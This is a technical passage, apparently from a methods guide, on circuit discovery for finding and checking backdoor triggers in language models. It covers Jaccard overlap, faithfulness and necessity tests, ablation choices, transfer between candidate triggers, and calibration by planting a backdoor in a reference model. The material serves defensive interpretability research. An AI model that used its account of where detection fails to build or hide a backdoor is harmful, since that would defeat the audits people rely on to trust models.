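Pooling pairs too early can combine two mechanisms into one circuit without lowering its score. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on addition and on recalling which object is in which box. They measured faithfulness, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. A circuit from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

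A defender who pooled a real trigger with a jailbreak could get a similar mixture and a similarly reassuring score. All candidates should also use the same prompt template, since *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates activate distinct circuits.

Each candidate needs several discovery runs, because the circuit can change when the prompts do. Méloux and colleagues resample the dataset with replacement 100 times and repeat discovery each time. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits from three discovery sets had Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0, but in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the average index between repeated runs fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. Keeping the edges that appear in most runs of one candidate is a reasonable compromise, and it raised circuit accuracy by about five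 percentage points in the second study.

### Agreement between candidates

Suppose a model has 1,000 edges and circuit discovery keeps six of them for each of three candidates. Edges 1 to 4 are in early layers, 5 to 8 are in the middle, and 9 to 11 are near the output.

| Candidate | Source | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| A | Leaked text | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 |
| B | Weight differences, completed by hand | 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 |
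| C | Gradient-guided search | 4, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 |

A and B share five edges out of seven that appear in either circuit, so their Jaccard index is 5/7, or 0.71. C shares two edges with each of the others, and each comparison involves ten edges in total, so both indices are 0.20. For comparison, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, gives the approximate index for two random circuits of k edges in a graph of |E| edges:

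$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k}{2|E| - k}$$

With k = 6 and |E| = 1,000, this is 0.003. An index of 0.20 is more than 60 times higher, yet it comes from only two edges near the output.

Edges 9 and 10 appear in all three circuits, but they may just help produce the target answer. The defender can check by running discovery on ordinary inputs that lead to the same answer, as Lasnier and colleagues did with French text. Edges 2, 5 and 6 are more interesting because A and B share them despite coming from different kinds of evidence, and C lacks them. Edges 1 and 3 may respond to words that differ between A and B, or they may be noise. If two runs of A on fresh prompts also had an index of about 0.7, the difference between A and B would be no larger than ordinary variation. The four edges unique to C could belong to a substitute trigger, an ordinary weakness or a second backdoor.

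The Jaccard index is less useful when circuits differ in size. If a six-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 24-edge circuit, the index is only 0.25. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger one, which would be 1 in this example. Repeated runs in that study on the task of naming the person who receives an object had a median Jaccard index of 0.53 and a median containment of 0.93.

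Agreement between A and B would mean less if both had come from gradient searches, which minimise similar losses on similar prompts and so can converge on the same kind of substitute. Results from unrelated search methods still share some bias, because the defender keeps only strings that produce the target and applies the same metric and discovery method to all of them. To estimate this bias, the defender could run the whole procedure on a clean model, or on the suspect model with a target that nobody suspects. Edges that also appear in these control circuits probably reflect the procedure rather than the backdoor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for testing findings against explicit alternatives, because interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks.

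### Different circuits with the same function

Low overlap does not prove that two candidates use different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, with prompts made of rarer or more common words. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same kind of words. Yet when circuits were tested on prompts from other runs, their accuracy was 99–102% of their accuracy on their own test prompts.

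The researchers then checked whether the same analysis could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

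Mahale disputes that differing circuits are usually interchangeable. He varied seven choices in the analysis of a single task in GPT-2 small, including the discovery objective, the metric and the control, and obtained 7,561 usable results. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. The circuits also agreed barely more often than chance on which prompts they answered correctly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

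A third of these circuits had only ten edges and were right about half the time, so they reveal little about how faithful circuits compare with each other. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits with 95% accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports raw agreement of 78–93% between circuits, but this doesn't show that they share errors either, because two circuits that are each right 92% of the time would agree on 85% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Transfer tests are therefore more informative than edge overlap or raw agreement.

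### Faithfulness, necessity and random circuits

Rai and colleagues measure faithfulness by applying the recovery formula to a whole circuit. The circuit's edges carry activations from the triggered input, and all other edges carry activations from the control.

If the logit difference is +4 on the triggered input and −2 on the control, a circuit that brings it to +3.4 has a faithfulness of (3.4 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.9. To test necessity, the defender does the reverse, giving control activations to the circuit and triggered ones to everything else. If the logit difference falls to −1.4, the rest of the model has a faithfulness of 0.1. The defender should also check that the attack success rate falls without a drop in ordinary accuracy.

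A circuit can score 0.1 by chance. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that random circuits scored 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so the recovered circuit has to do better than random circuits of the same size. In one test in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of heads that the researchers had named did no better than a random set of the same size, or than no heads at all. A larger set of 189 heads did much better than random heads from the same layers, on prompts that had not been used to choose the set.

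Random circuits made of uniformly chosen edges may not form a connected path to the output, which makes them easy to beat. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) instead builds random circuits from complete paths between input and output. It draws 100 of them and tests whether the circuit under study would be more faithful than a random one at least 90% of the time. The circuit passes at the 5% significance level if it beats at least 96 of the 100.

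### The hypothesis tests of Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. The independence test checks whether the performance of the model without the circuit is still statistically related to that of the full model. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and measures how much removing one of the path's edges matters. A circuit fails if removing one of its own edges matters no more than that.

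They applied the tests to two synthetic circuits written directly into a model and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Test | Synthetic circuits | Sequence copying | Python documentation | Recipient's name | Span of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

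The discovered circuits for names and years were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But both included unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the year circuit and a fifth of those in the name circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Passing the first two tests can be weak evidence. A circuit passes the equivalence test when the data do not show a difference, and the independence test when they do not show a relationship, so a defender with only 20 prompts might see a pass only because the sample is small. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real failures. The equivalence test also ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit that overshoots badly on half the prompts and undershoots badly on the other half would pass.

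A defender does not always want a minimal circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality, from circuits with at least one essential component to circuits from which no subset of components can be removed. The strict grades exclude the spare branches of OR gates, and those branches can keep a backdoor working.

Later work has shown that passing such tests does not identify a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues test a fixed circuit, not the stability of the process that found it. The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* differed in structure, yet all of them beat 100 random ones. Removing each one reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that a search penalising overlap can find faithful circuits that share few edges.

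### Scores that depend on the ablation method

A faithfulness score also depends on how the activations outside the circuit are replaced. "Interpretability in the Wild" reported that its circuit for naming recipients reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. The score rose when they removed edges instead of whole components. It fell when they used activations from individual control inputs instead of their average, and when they removed components at every token position instead of only the specified ones.

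A tiny model that calculates the proportion of x's in a sequence shows why no single method is correct. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys the position information and makes the edge seem essential. Similarly, zeroing could reveal the components in Khilar's model that read the user's guess, which a matched control leaves out.

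The way a circuit is tested can change its score greatly, even when the circuit keeps most of the model. *CircuitKIT* reports an EAP-IG circuit with 371 of the model's 528 components. It scored 1.00 when control activations replaced the other components and 0.35 when zeros replaced them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised the accuracy of a shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

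A defender should choose what will replace the removed activations before seeing the results and, if the circuit is made of edges, test it by removing edges. Activations from matched controls are the best main replacement for explaining what the trigger changes. Repeating the test with zeros or averages shows how much the circuit relies on components that do not respond to the trigger.

Necessity scores can also mislead. For two of the circuits Shi and colleagues tested, replacing only the circuit's activations with control values did more damage than replacing all of the model's activations. Some of the damage may therefore come from mixing activations from two inputs, so it helps to compare the results with zero ablation.

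### Transfer to a held-out candidate

In the toy example, the defender could find a circuit with A and B and then test it on C. Rai and colleagues measure the shortfall when a circuit found on dataset i replaces the one found on dataset j:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Here f is faithfulness, and Cᵢ is the circuit found on dataset Dᵢ. If candidate C's own circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on C's pairs and the circuit from A and B has 0.4 on the same pairs, the shortfall is 0.5. Rai and colleagues count a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeds the variation from resampling the test prompts. The defender should also disable the circuit and check whether C still works.

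Transfer needs to be tested in both directions. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt variants and found that circuits transferred both ways in 43 pairs, one way in 86 and neither way in seven. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for two-way and 0.55 for one-way transfer, so the overlap between circuits could not distinguish the two. One-way transfer may mean that one circuit includes the other, as could happen if one candidate were a fragment of another.

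Good transfer to a held-out candidate is most convincing when that candidate came from a different search method. It still doesn't guarantee that the attacker's trigger uses the same circuit, since all the candidates may be substitutes. Failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the held-out candidate might be a jailbreak that the filter missed.

### Calibration with a planted backdoor

The defender can estimate how far to trust an inverted trigger by repeating the procedure on a backdoor with a known trigger. This test is a proposal and is not yet established. The two-cue experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* follows a similar logic but did not involve trigger inversion.

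1. Plant a backdoor of the suspected type in a clean reference model, ideally one with the same architecture as the suspect. Match the suspected target behaviour and the likely length and position of the trigger.
2. Have someone who does not know the trigger recover candidates with the same methods and settings as for the suspect model.
3. Build pairs from both the recovered and the real trigger, using the same prompts and the same rules for choosing controls.
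4. Run the same discovery method on both sets of pairs and compare the circuits.
5. Repeat with several triggers and poisoning rates.

| Measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate of each trigger | The same model before poisoning |
| Recall and precision of edges, by layer | Repeated runs with the real trigger, and random circuits of equal size |
| Faithfulness of each circuit on the other trigger's pairs | Faithfulness on its own pairs |
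| Real trigger's success after disabling the recovered trigger's circuit | Disabling the real trigger's circuit or a random one |
| Ordinary accuracy after disabling the circuit | The intact model |

For example, suppose the real trigger gives a circuit of 100 edges, the recovered trigger gives a circuit of 80, and the two circuits share 60. Recall is 60%, precision is 75%, and the Jaccard index is 60/120, or 0.5. If 30 of the real circuit's edges are in early layers and the recovered circuit includes only six of them, early recall is 20%, while recall in the remaining layers is 54/70, or 77%. The defender could then place some trust in the later part of a circuit recovered from the suspect model, but very little in the early part, which covers how the model detects the trigger.

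The disabling test matters most to someone who wants to remove the backdoor. If the real trigger's success rate falls from 98% to 3% while ordinary accuracy barely changes, the approximate trigger was good enough in that case, but one success doesn't show that the method is reliable. Even if the method works on five out of five planted backdoors, its true success rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence, while 20 out of 20 would raise that lower limit to 86%. These figures apply only to backdoors like the planted ones, and an attacker may have used a different training method or designed the trigger to resist inversion.
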